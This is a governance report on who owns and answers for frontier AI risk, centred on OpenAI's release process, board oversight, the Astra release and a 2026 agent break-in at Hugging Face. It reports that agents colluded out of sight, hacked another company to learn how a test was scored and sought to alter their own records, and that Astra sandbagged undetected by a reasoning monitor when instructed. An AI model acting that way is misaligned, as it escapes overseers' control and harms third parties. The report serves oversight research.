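# Who answers for frontier AI risk: ownership and accountability in AI companies and governments

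## What it means to own a risk

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Past some level of skill, a model that can explain chemistry and repair software can also help a person make a weapon or break into a network. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) groups the catastrophic risks in the usual way: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and dangerous behaviour by models acting on their own.

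The leading developers have each published a safety framework, a policy on how the company assesses and responds to severe risks from its models. Somebody still has to weigh the evidence before a release and decide that the danger is small enough. If that decision is wrong, many of the people it harms may never have dealt with the company. The questions of who made the decision, who could have stopped it and who has to answer for it are about organisations more than software. Banks and airlines faced these questions long before AI companies did, and much of the vocabulary comes from those industries and from the study of government.

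### Doing the work and answering for it

Responsibility means having a job to do, and accountability means having to answer for how it went. An engineer who tests a model for dangerous knowledge of biology is responsible for the test. The person who must later explain to a board or a court why the company released the model is accountable for the release, and may never have seen a test result. People often use the two words interchangeably in everyday speech. The public administration scholar Mark Bovens (2007) notes in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* that French, German, Spanish and Japanese have no exact equivalent of "accountability".

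Bovens wanted a definition of accountability strict enough to show whether European officials answer to anyone. He defines it as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, must explain and justify some conduct. The forum, such as a superior, a parliament, a court or an audit office, can question the explanation and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences.

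Scholars disagree about whether consequences belong in the definition of accountability. Bovens includes them because the possibility of a penalty, even one that is never imposed, distinguishes being held to account from just providing information. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because consequences can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and can include a veto over the actor's decision. The forum does not have to impose them itself. An audit office that exposes waste usually cannot punish anyone, but parliament can then press the minister.

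Openness alone does not meet this standard. When a company publishes two hundred pages of test results, no particular reader has the right to demand a better answer, and nothing has to happen if the results are alarming. Consulting outsiders before a release also falls short, because accountability in Bovens's sense concerns what the actor has already done. An explanation after a catastrophe is of little use to its victims, but Bovens adds that people who expect to face questions may act differently in the first place. For frontier AI, most of the value of accountability has to come from that effect.

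### The problem of many hands

Different people choose a model's training data, train the model, test it and build its filters, and managers set the release date. If the model then contributes to a disaster, they all had a part in it, though no one person caused all of it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, a 1980 article about decisions in the modern state.

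Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, examined the problem in oil spills, bank failures and the attacks of September 11, 2001. He argues that blaming individuals tends to single out people who could not have prevented the outcome, or lets a leader "take responsibility" without facing consequences. Blaming only the organisation treats all its members as equally guilty or equally excused, whatever each did, which weakens their reasons to be careful. Thompson does not object to fining organisations, but he thinks fines alone are not enough.

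Thompson also thinks that individuals are excused too easily. A common excuse is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If that excuses one person, it excuses the next person too, and in the end nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient act been present. Companies racing to build AI make the same excuse about their competitors, and the same reply seems to apply. Ignorance is a weak defence as well. An executive can be responsible for a particular mistake without having foreseen it if mistakes of that kind were probable, as they are when staff have strong incentives to finish fast.

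Even so, the harm can exceed the sum of everyone's fair share of the blame. Thompson proposes assigning responsibility in advance. An organisation should charge specific people with watching its structure and correcting faults that could lead to disaster, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they fail. This means involving more people, "but with more precisely defined responsibilities". Waiting until after a disaster to assign responsibility works badly. The commission that investigated the September 11 attacks deliberately blamed no individual, and one of its chairs later explained that a list of bad actors would have broken up the commission.

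Thompson wants these overseers to be independent and knowledgeable, but he admits that the two requirements are in tension, because knowledge of an organisation comes largely from inside it. The tension is especially strong in frontier AI, where the people who know an unreleased model best work for the company that wants to sell it.

### Risk owners and risk acceptance

Companies have a narrower way to assign responsibility in advance, which is to name a risk owner, the person who manages a particular risk and answers for the result. *Risk management* (2021), a draft standard vocabulary from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines a risk owner as a "person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage risk". The owner needs both, because someone who answers for a risk without the power to change anything may be blamed for failures they could not prevent.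 A committee could qualify as an "entity", but Thompson's argument suggests that a committee can recreate the problem of many hands.

Safeguards seldom remove a risk completely. The risk that remains is called residual risk, and risk acceptance is the decision that it is low enough to go ahead. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard sequence. An organisation first sets criteria for tolerable risk, then analyses the risk and compares it with those criteria. If the risk is too high, the organisation adds safeguards and assesses the risk again. Once the risk meets the criteria, the organisation can release the product.

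In aviation, the criteria come from outside the company. The US Federal Aviation Administration limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) convert this to one per 114,155 years of flying by a single plane. When they wrote, in early 2025, no AI developer had stated a comparable limit. Each company set one implicitly through the safeguards it chose. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers instead rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger some action. In some frameworks, reaching a threshold rules out release, while in others it requires added protections. Many developers also leave out the safety margin that the EU's code of practice requires to allow for weak tests or for safeguards that users get around. As a result, outsiders often cannot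 tell how much risk a company has accepted.

Developers usually accept risks one at a time. Ziosi and colleagues found no settled method for adding them up, or even for deciding whether one unacceptable risk should rule out the whole model. A company could have one owner for the risk of biological weapons and another for the risk of cyberattacks, but nobody responsible for the total risk. Companies also often use their newest models internally before selling them, and little is known about who approves that use, so the first real decision to accept a risk may come well before release.

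### The three lines model

Large organisations commonly divide these roles according to the three lines model. *The IIA's Three Lines Model*, a position paper from the Institute of Internal Auditors, sets out the best-known version. First-line managers deliver the product and own and manage the risks that come with it. Second-line specialists, often under a chief risk officer, monitor those risks, advise the managers and question their judgement. The third line is internal audit, which is independent of management. It audits the other two lines to check whether controls work, and reports to the board. The board decides how much risk the organisation should take. It delegates responsibility to management but remains ultimately accountable.

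The lines describe roles, and one person can hold a first-line and a second-line role at once. The IIA acknowledges that second-line staff take part in management's decisions and so are "never fully independent from management", whoever they report to. Auditors protect their independence by making no management decisions and not auditing work they recently ran. The board hires and fires the head of internal audit. In July 2026 the IIA replaced the paper with a new statement written mainly for boards. The new statement keeps the same core structure, according to an accounting firm's summary, *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026).

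Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argued that AI companies should adopt internal audit, the third line, partly because dangerous abilities can arise in a model without anyone noticing. He also cautioned that audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that its value depends on whether auditors can recognise bad practices. Recognising them is difficult while experts still disagree about what good practice is.

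Campos and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation SaferAI, made the fullest attempt to apply the whole arrangement to frontier AI. In their framework, a senior manager owns each risk, and a register records the owner's name, the level of risk before and after safeguards, and the plan for reducing it. Managers follow written go/no-go rules. A chief risk officer runs the process and challenges the managers but owns no risks, because someone who both advises on decisions and makes them has a conflict of interest. A board committee oversees senior management, and internal and external auditors test the system. The framework also covers outside disclosure and staff culture. It includes safe ways for staff to report problems, because each layer of management has a motive to pass only good news upwards.

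Campos and colleagues argue that without a chief risk officer, deadlines override concerns about risk. Without board oversight, a company drifts towards short-term performance, and without audit the whole process can become "purely performative". They also want most of the work done before the final training run, when there is less pressure to meet a release date. They base these recommendations on experience in other industries and did not test them inside an AI company. They also concede that nobody can yet show rigorously that a given set of safeguards keeps risk below a stated limit. Adoption has been limited too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which compared twelve companies, judged that risk ownership "remains poorly defined".

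### An invented release

Suppose a company plans to release a model on June 1. In April, its testers find that the model helps people without laboratory training fix failed attempts to grow a virus. The testers evaluate the risk by measuring how much the model helps and recording how sure they are. The risk owner is the executive in charge of preventing biological misuse. She has the budget to build a filter against dangerous requests and the authority to hold the model back until the filter works. By mid-May, the filter blocks 98% of dangerous requests in the company's tests. The company requires at least 95%, so she records the residual risk as low in the risk register.

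The chief risk officer challenges that entry. His staff find that the testers wrote every request in English. They try again in Korean, and the filter stops only 70. The chief executive decides whether to accept the residual risk. The file now contains an objection and a result below 95, so the chief executive postpones the release by three weeks while the risk owner's team repairs the filter. The board's risk committee oversees the decision. It reads the same file, asks the chief executive to defend the decision, and could recommend replacing a chief executive who had ignored the objection. In the autumn, the internal auditors check that the filter in service is the one the company tested, and they report directly to the committee.

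In the same case without a chief risk officer, the testers report 98, which is true. The risk owner, whose own team built the filter, sees no reason to doubt it, and the chief executive accepts the risk because 98 is more than 95. The committee receives a file that shows no problem. The auditors might well ask why nobody tested in Korean, but they arrive in the autumn, months after the model's public release in June.

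If someone has used the model, in Korean, to grow a virus, everyone involved has an excuse. The testers ran the agreed tests, the risk owner met the rule, the chief executive relied on the risk owner, and the board relied on all of them. The company had a risk owner, a board and an auditor, but it still had the problem of many hands because nobody was responsible for questioning the test result before the release.

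### Five questions

Any arrangement for managing severe risks from AI, in a company or a ministry, has to answer five questions:

1. Who owns the risk?
2. Who may accept it?
3. Who can challenge that decision?
4. Who oversees the people who make it?
5. What happens if the decision was wrong?

A job title does not settle who owns a risk. ISO's definition also requires authority, so it matters whether the person can pay for safeguards or delay a release. Someone else may decide whether to accept the risk, as in the example, and the owner must then report the residual risk honestly. A challenger argues over the evidence before a decision takes effect, while an overseer may see the decision only later and needs power over the people who made it, though the two roles can look alike on an organisation chart. A wrong decision might lead to a fine, a dismissal, a recall of the model or no consequence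 at all. If there is no consequence, the people who answered for the decision have, in Bovens's terms, only supplied information.

### Two duties of government

A government has to deal with the risks that companies' models create for the public. It also has to manage its own use of AI, for example when a benefits office uses a model to sort claims. These duties are separate, but rules for one can easily be mistaken for rules for the other.

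*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the director of the White House budget office, tells US agencies to empower "accountable" officials at the lowest appropriate level to identify, assess, mitigate and accept risk from the agencies' own use of AI. If an AI system's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, an independent review must take place before anyone accepts the risk. If such a system cannot meet the minimum safety practices, the agency must stop using it unless the agency's chief AI officer, who may not delegate this power, grants a written waiver.

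The memorandum is clear about who may accept a risk and who reviews it first, but it excludes "regulatory actions designed to prescribe law or policy regarding non-agency uses of AI". It can be used to identify the official who accepted the risk if a model in a benefits office wrongly cuts off thousands of pensioners, but not to identify anyone responsible if a company's model helps a stranger grow a virus.

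A regulator of companies' models has to be both a forum and an actor in Bovens's sense. Companies explain their releases to it, and it must explain to a minister or a parliament why it allowed them. A country can have officials who may question every developer but no one in government who answers for the risk itself.

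## OpenAI: who decides whether a model is released

The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the safety framework that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses for its release decisions. It covers only "severe harm", meaning that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three AI abilities that could lead to harm on that scale: helping to make biological and chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself, which is called AI self-improvement.

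Each ability has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-protected networks. A model that reaches Critical creates a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new forms of attack on such systems given only a broad goal. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. A Critical model needs them during development too, because it could do harm before it is released.

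This version of the framework dates from April 15, 2025. OpenAI promised a revision in August 2026 but does not appear to have published one. When it wrote about its model Astra that September, it still linked to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), its announcement of the 2025 version.

### From test results to a decision

The framework and its Appendix B, a single page on decision-making, describe six steps:

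1. Before a release, staff run automated tests of the three abilities and put the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of leaders from different parts of OpenAI, reads the report and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can first ask for slower and more expensive checks, such as laboratory studies or attacks by expert testers.
3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against them, the evidence that those safeguards work and the residual risk.
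4. The SAG judges whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger safeguards or a more limited release.
5. OpenAI's leadership, which means the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk.
6. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the board, can review the decision and demand reports. The board can reverse it.

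OpenAI expects most releases to reuse safeguards from earlier ones, so steps 3 and 4 may often be quick. If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the SAG decides.

The SAG has no veto. Under Appendix B, leadership can decide without the group's participation, and the group cannot "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the members for one-year terms and picks the chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. Advisers who depend on the chief executive for reappointment have some reason not to object. The framework also mildly discourages objections by asking the SAG to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing severe risks.

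The framework names no risk owners. ISO defines a risk owner as someone with both accountability and authority for a risk. The chief executive comes closest, because he or she makes the final decision and decides how much to spend on safeguards. This has the advantage of making one person accountable for the total risk, but the same person also decides whether to accept that risk, and everyone who challenges the decision beforehand works for the chief executive. Changes to the framework go through the same chain, so a chief executive who finds a threshold inconvenient can change it unless the board objects.

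OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. Thompson rejected a similar excuse, that someone else would have done it anyway, but OpenAI attaches conditions. It must rigorously confirm what the competitor did and find that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also stay more protective than the competitor and publicly acknowledge the change.

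Outsiders see only part of the process. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results for each tracked ability and its reasons for going ahead. OpenAI also describes the safeguards if the model is beyond a High threshold. It may redact or summarise any of this. It does not specifically promise to publish the SAG's recommendation, although it keeps a record and employees can ask for a summary. Staff could therefore find out if the chief executive overruled the SAG, but the public would probably have to rely on a broader promise to disclose any other context that was "decisive" in the decision.

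### What the Frontier Governance Framework adds

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, largely to satisfy regulators. It explains how the company complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and with the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. It does not replace the older document, which OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement is still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

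The new framework sets a much lower threshold for the harms it covers, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It also adds two kinds of risk, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. It sorts models into tiers, and the top tier for cyberattacks repeats the definition of Critical almost word for word. OpenAI says it leaves a safety margin, for example by treating a model as having crossed a threshold when it cannot rule this out.

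The most useful addition requires OpenAI to write down why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that reasoning. Later reviewers can then compare what happened with what the company expected. The document does not specify who signs this justification.

A section headed "Allocation of responsibility for risk management" lists two companies and no people. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with the California law. OpenAI Ireland Limited is the legal provider of the models in the EU and is responsible for complying with the code of practice. Its board oversees systemic risk, the EU's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. For details of release decisions, the section refers readers back to Appendix B. A regulator can fine a legal entity but cannot learn from its name whom to question about a badly designed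 test.

Elsewhere, the document lists individual posts whose holders may propose changes to it, though this does not make them responsible for a risk. The list also includes the SAG, alongside the chief information security officer, the general counsel and the heads of Safety Systems and Preparedness. (OpenAI disputes a Financial Times report that it disbanded the Preparedness team in July 2026, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).) The legal department runs the amendment process, and important changes go to the SSC and the Irish board for oversight.

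### One committee and two boards

Appendix B refers to "the Board", but OpenAI reorganised six months after publishing it. Since October 2025, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation has controlled a for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC, and each has its own board. The SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board and oversees safety across both organisations. Presumably the Foundation's board is now the one that can reverse a release.

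The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the reorganisation, and OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from the agreement's first anniversary, the memorandum keeps the Foundation in control and requires it to give the SSC proper staff and resources. It also gave the Foundation a year to add a director who does not sit on the company's board.

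The critics mainly object that the two boards are nearly the same. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, and Bret Taylor chairs both. Two bank executives joined both boards in July 2026. If the Foundation's board votes by simple majority, reversing a release takes six votes, at least four of them from directors of the company that made the release. The *Report Card* argues that these directors cannot be relied on to put the Foundation's charitable mission first while the company prepares to sell shares to the public. It also objects that Altman and other directors hold personal stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI. The same critics had told Bonta in May 2026 that the structure lacked "sufficient safeguards to preserve independent oversight". Another group, the Not For Private Gain coalition, doubted in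 November 2025 that a handful of part-time directors could do the SSC's job.

OpenAI does not appear to have answered the complaint about overlap directly. Its general defence, which the OpenAI Foundation repeated in September 2026, is that the nonprofit controls the company and that a year of review by the two attorneys general strengthened the arrangement. The Foundation added that its governance is stronger "with people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". Some overlap can be useful, because directors who sit on the company's board know more about what it is doing. This is Thompson's tension between knowledge and independence. But nine out of 11 is a lot of overlap, and it leaves two independent directors who can object to a release but cannot outvote the rest.

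The Foundation made that statement on September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the memorandum's deadline, when it appointed Paul Christiano, the second of the two. The first, Zico Kolter, chairs the SSC. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded a nonprofit that works on aligning advanced AI with human interests. He joined the SSC and is a nonvoting observer on the company's board.

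Christiano also kept his job when he joined, as a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests frontier models. The Foundation says he will recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This deals with the most obvious conflict of interest, but it also means CAISI loses his help with evaluations.

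Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He wrote that joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and that outsiders should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

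### Astra: from pause to release

OpenAI had released its first Critical model six days before Christiano's appointment. On the night of August 6, 2026, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, which was still in development. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), but had not yet decided that Astra was Critical.

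OpenAI then paused only the internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. It had already stopped some training for a different reason, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI responded by halting reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. The company held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on August 28.

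On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI announced both that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI released the model on September 3, 27 days after the first announcement, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to its advanced cybersecurity functions.

OpenAI has not said which person ordered the August pause, but it has described who can stop an individual training run. When monitoring software raises its most serious kind of alert, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the run.

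The clearest statement about who cleared the release is one sentence in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model. It says that an internal Safeguards Report informed the SAG's recommendation and the leadership's determination that the safeguards were sufficient. This matches steps 3 to 5 of the chain. The sentence probably means that the SAG favoured release, although it does not quite say so. Under Appendix B, "leadership" means Altman or someone he designated, but the sentence does not specify which. OpenAI's three posts before the release and its *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, do not mention the SSC, so readers cannot tell from them whether the committee reviewed the decision before it took effect.

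OpenAI published much more about the evidence. Its experts tested whether Astra was Critical by having it attack a widely used browser. They supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version that lacked some protections, and 12 hours later it had adapted the attack to the official release. In a separate test, it found unknown flaws in a well-protected operating system and used one to gain higher privileges within 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security firm, found weaker evidence. Astra solved 86 of the firm's 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, but it did not defeat any fully hardened target. OpenAI chose the more cautious classification.

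The evidence for the safeguards was also substantial. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber requests written to trick models into helping, while Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also built a test modelled on the Hugging Face break-in. The test gave a model a very hard problem and the chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding test system. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attacked in 55.4% of cases at its highest setting, while Astra never attacked. Four outside firms tried to get round the safeguards and found no method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure.

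The same report also describes a weakness in OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI relies partly on software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, and Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes there. Researchers told both models to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge, and to hide it. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught nearly every case with Sol but fewer than 11% with Astra. OpenAI wrote that if the model tried this without being told to, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Monitors that could also see a model's actions did much better in some other tests. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but the institute could not complete its tests of Astra working as an agent.

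These findings also affect the decision chain, because step 2 relies on tests to show what a model can do. A model that can hide its abilities could weaken every later step. OpenAI points out that Astra mostly evaded monitors when researchers instructed it to, and that it broke fewer safety restrictions than Sol overall. Six days after the release, the company added a caution to the report that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

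The public also cannot check the full case for release. OpenAI publishes only a summary of the safeguards and withholds some details in the internal report because they might help attackers. That is a sensible reason, but it means outsiders cannot tell whether the SAG saw a serious objection that the summary omits.

OpenAI described what a Critical cyber model needs before release in the same September 1 post in which it judged Astra ready. Under the 2025 framework, if a model reached Critical, OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard, but the framework gives examples of safeguards only for High models. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. In August 2026 it introduced stricter security rules and said it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework. *OpenAI is rewriting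 its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported the planned revision, but OpenAI released Astra before completing it.

In the company's defence, good safeguards matter more than an up-to-date document, and these ones took time and computing power. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and estimated that monitoring increased the computing power needed for the work it covered by roughly 20%. But a standard constrains the person who accepts a risk much more if it exists before the results arrive. The April 2025 critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already warned that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because it generally did not say how sure OpenAI had to be that a safeguard worked.

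If the decision to release Astra proves wrong, the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to check the new evidence and review its safeguards, and the board can reverse the decision. Employees can report violations of the framework, and OpenAI promises "appropriate and proportional corrective action" if it confirms them. But neither framework sets a penalty for a chief executive who follows every step and still accepts too much risk.

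## OpenAI in 2026: a reorganisation, a break-in and three dismissals

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face. Unlike in a planned release, the people in OpenAI's decision-making chain had no report to read and no deadline for a decision. OpenAI was reorganising its safety staff at the time. In the autumn it dismissed three safety employees, two of whom had helped to investigate the break-in.

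### Safety and research under one executive

*OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) reported on July 11 that an executive in charge of both research and safety would take over the head of safety's role. OpenAI's agents coincidentally began their attack on Hugging Face the same day.

The merger has practical advantages. An executive who runs both groups can move researchers onto a safeguard without negotiating for them, and safety staff are less likely to hear about a new model late. But if safety staff want to delay a training run and the researchers object, the person who settles the dispute is also responsible for research progress. The dispute may go no further than that person, in which case neither the chief executive nor the SSC learns that anyone objected. Campos and colleagues would separate the two jobs for this kind of reason.

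The Financial Times, as summarised by Constantin, reported that at the end of July OpenAI also shut down its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Senior staff in other teams reportedly took over the work, with one person responsible for biological dangers and another for hacking, and apparently nobody lost their job. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) gave a similar account. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* revealed that OpenAI had earlier broken up another group, which promoted the company's mission, and moved the group's seven employees elsewhere. The Preparedness team, by contrast, had a direct part in judging models.

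OpenAI disputes the Financial Times report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, which had published Constantin's article without first asking OpenAI for comment. The spokesperson said the company has research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, who all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

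Both accounts describe a senior person for each kind of risk, but they disagree about whether there is still a team as well. The three subjects match the three abilities that the Preparedness Framework tracks, so this is the closest OpenAI has come to describing risk owners. But the spokesperson named only Jain, and did not say whether the leaders under her can pay for safeguards or delay a release. It is also unclear whether Jain is the executive who took charge of both research and safety or works for that person.

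### One team or several owners

Constantin's main worry was that "no single team now holds the whole picture". A central team can notice when dangers combine, as when a model that hides its reasoning weakens the monitoring that protects against both hacking and the misuse of biology. It can also take responsibility for the total risk, which nobody might take on if several teams each owned a part. It also helps if the people who assess a model do not depend on its builders for promotion.

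Owners inside the building teams have the advantage of knowing the model while it is still taking shape, when they can ask for a different design. A central team that first sees a nearly finished model can do little except delay it, and the builders may come to treat safety as that team's job. Naming one owner for each risk also fits Thompson's advice to define responsibilities precisely.

The break-in shows how, under this second arrangement, a risk that falls between three owners can easily end up with none. The agents hacked a company, so the leader for cybersecurity had an obvious interest. They also worked together without permission and looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions. That is closer to loss of control, which OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework covers but which is not among the three leaders' subjects. Somebody else may have been responsible for the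 test environment.

The SAG and Jain still have a view of all three subjects. But the SAG advises on reports that other people write, and a manager who has approved her subordinates' plans is badly placed to challenge them. It would probably be better to have risk owners inside the teams and a small group outside them that owns no risks and can question all the owners, which is roughly what Campos and colleagues propose. This would take OpenAI little effort, since the Preparedness team, if it still exists, could be the outside group.

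### Who was in charge of the test, and who noticed

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, running on several models, to take a test of hacking skill. About 1,200 agents that it meant to keep apart exchanged messages between July 8 and July 13, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. These two figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI. METR thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how OpenAI scored the test.

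OpenAI does not appear to have named the person who approved the test. Somebody must have accepted a risk, because the models were running without the safeguards that normally restrict hacking, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Testers have a good reason to remove those safeguards, since they learn little about a model's hacking ability if it refuses to hack. But OpenAI's release chain starts with test results, so the company has already taken the risk of running the test by the time the SAG reads them.

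There had been two earlier warning signs, which OpenAI later described in a technical report. In May, agents used an internal system in unexpected ways to communicate with one another, and in early July agents compromised the same system and caused an outage.

According to The New York Times, two employees warned executives months before the attack that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Twenty House Democrats repeated this account in a letter to OpenAI on October 29. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports on the letter.

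If the account is accurate, the executives knowingly accepted the risk to meet a deadline. They could not have foreseen this particular attack, but by Thompson's standard that does not excuse them. At the end of October OpenAI replayed the incident with its new monitors, which raised an alarm more than 30 hours before the break-in. Replays overstate how well a monitor performs, because its designers already know what happened, but this one still suggests that what the two employees asked for was achievable.

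### Who was told, and when

Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI said on July 21 that its models were involved (Fortune, 2026). Two days later OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the company was still investigating. On July 24 a spokesperson promised a review with outside advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee" (Fortune, 2026). The committee must have known about the incident by then, but it is unclear from the date whether it heard in time to influence the response.

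On July 29 Hugging Face published a 23-page report, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier post (Fortune, 2026). For most of a month, anyone who wanted a detailed account had to rely mainly on Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had attacked. OpenAI had contributed to Hugging Face's report, however, and investigating the behaviour of hundreds of agents takes time.

In July, AI safety experts argued that the attack showed OpenAI's models had reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. OpenAI's own announcement about Astra followed on August 7. The experts may have been wrong about the models in the attack, because one successful break-in does not prove that a model can defeat many well-protected systems. But the Preparedness Framework leaves this judgement to the SAG and OpenAI's leadership,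 and outsiders who disagree cannot force a review.

OpenAI went on to look for other cases, and by late September it was reviewing months of its agents' activity and notifying organisations whose systems they had affected, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Fortune reported that by mid-October the company had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most from May or June, including a breach of an Australian Medicare portal. OpenAI deserves some credit for this, since some of the victims might never have found out on their own. But organisations that learn of a breach months later have lost time they could have used to limit the damage.

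### Who investigated

OpenAI let outsiders examine its records. Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice to settle questions and provide more complete data. It gave them more than a thousand unredacted records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for its experiments.

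OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation, including the period that investigators could study, June 26 to July 13. Their remit left out earlier incidents during training, a later attack by agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation and its plans to fix the problem. OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public, except for the broad terms of the visit. METR stated that, apart from the cuts it described, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

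METR also worried that its report might discourage other AI companies from inviting investigators in, and it acknowledged that this influenced some of its judgement calls during drafting and editing. It stands by its conclusions, and it praised OpenAI for being "very forthcoming" and for setting a strong precedent. The visit probably did set one, but under these terms METR could explain what the agents did and had no mandate to find out who at OpenAI should have stopped them. American air accident investigators, by contrast, do not need an airline's permission to examine its records or publish what they find.

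METR wants future investigations to go further and establish whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work, according to The Decoder. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months and suggests that narrower inquiries could give the public the basic facts sooner.

On August 10, Representative Greg Casar of Texas led 28 members of Congress in asking OpenAI for more information about the security incident (Rep. Greg Casar's office, 2026, *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident*). They complained that OpenAI had not released the relevant logs. OpenAI replied on August 31 by pointing them to a conference talk, a blog post and the research by METR and Redwood, according to the follow-up letter from Casar's office. Casar called the company's unwillingness to provide the information "deeply concerning"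 and set a new deadline of September 15, his office announced. In October the lawmakers added that the August reply had not mentioned the two employees' warnings.

The members of Congress who sent these letters were a weak forum in Bovens's sense. They could ask questions and criticise the answers in public, but individual members cannot compel a company to reply. That takes a subpoena, usually from a committee, so OpenAI could decide how much to explain.

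### What changed, and who paid for it

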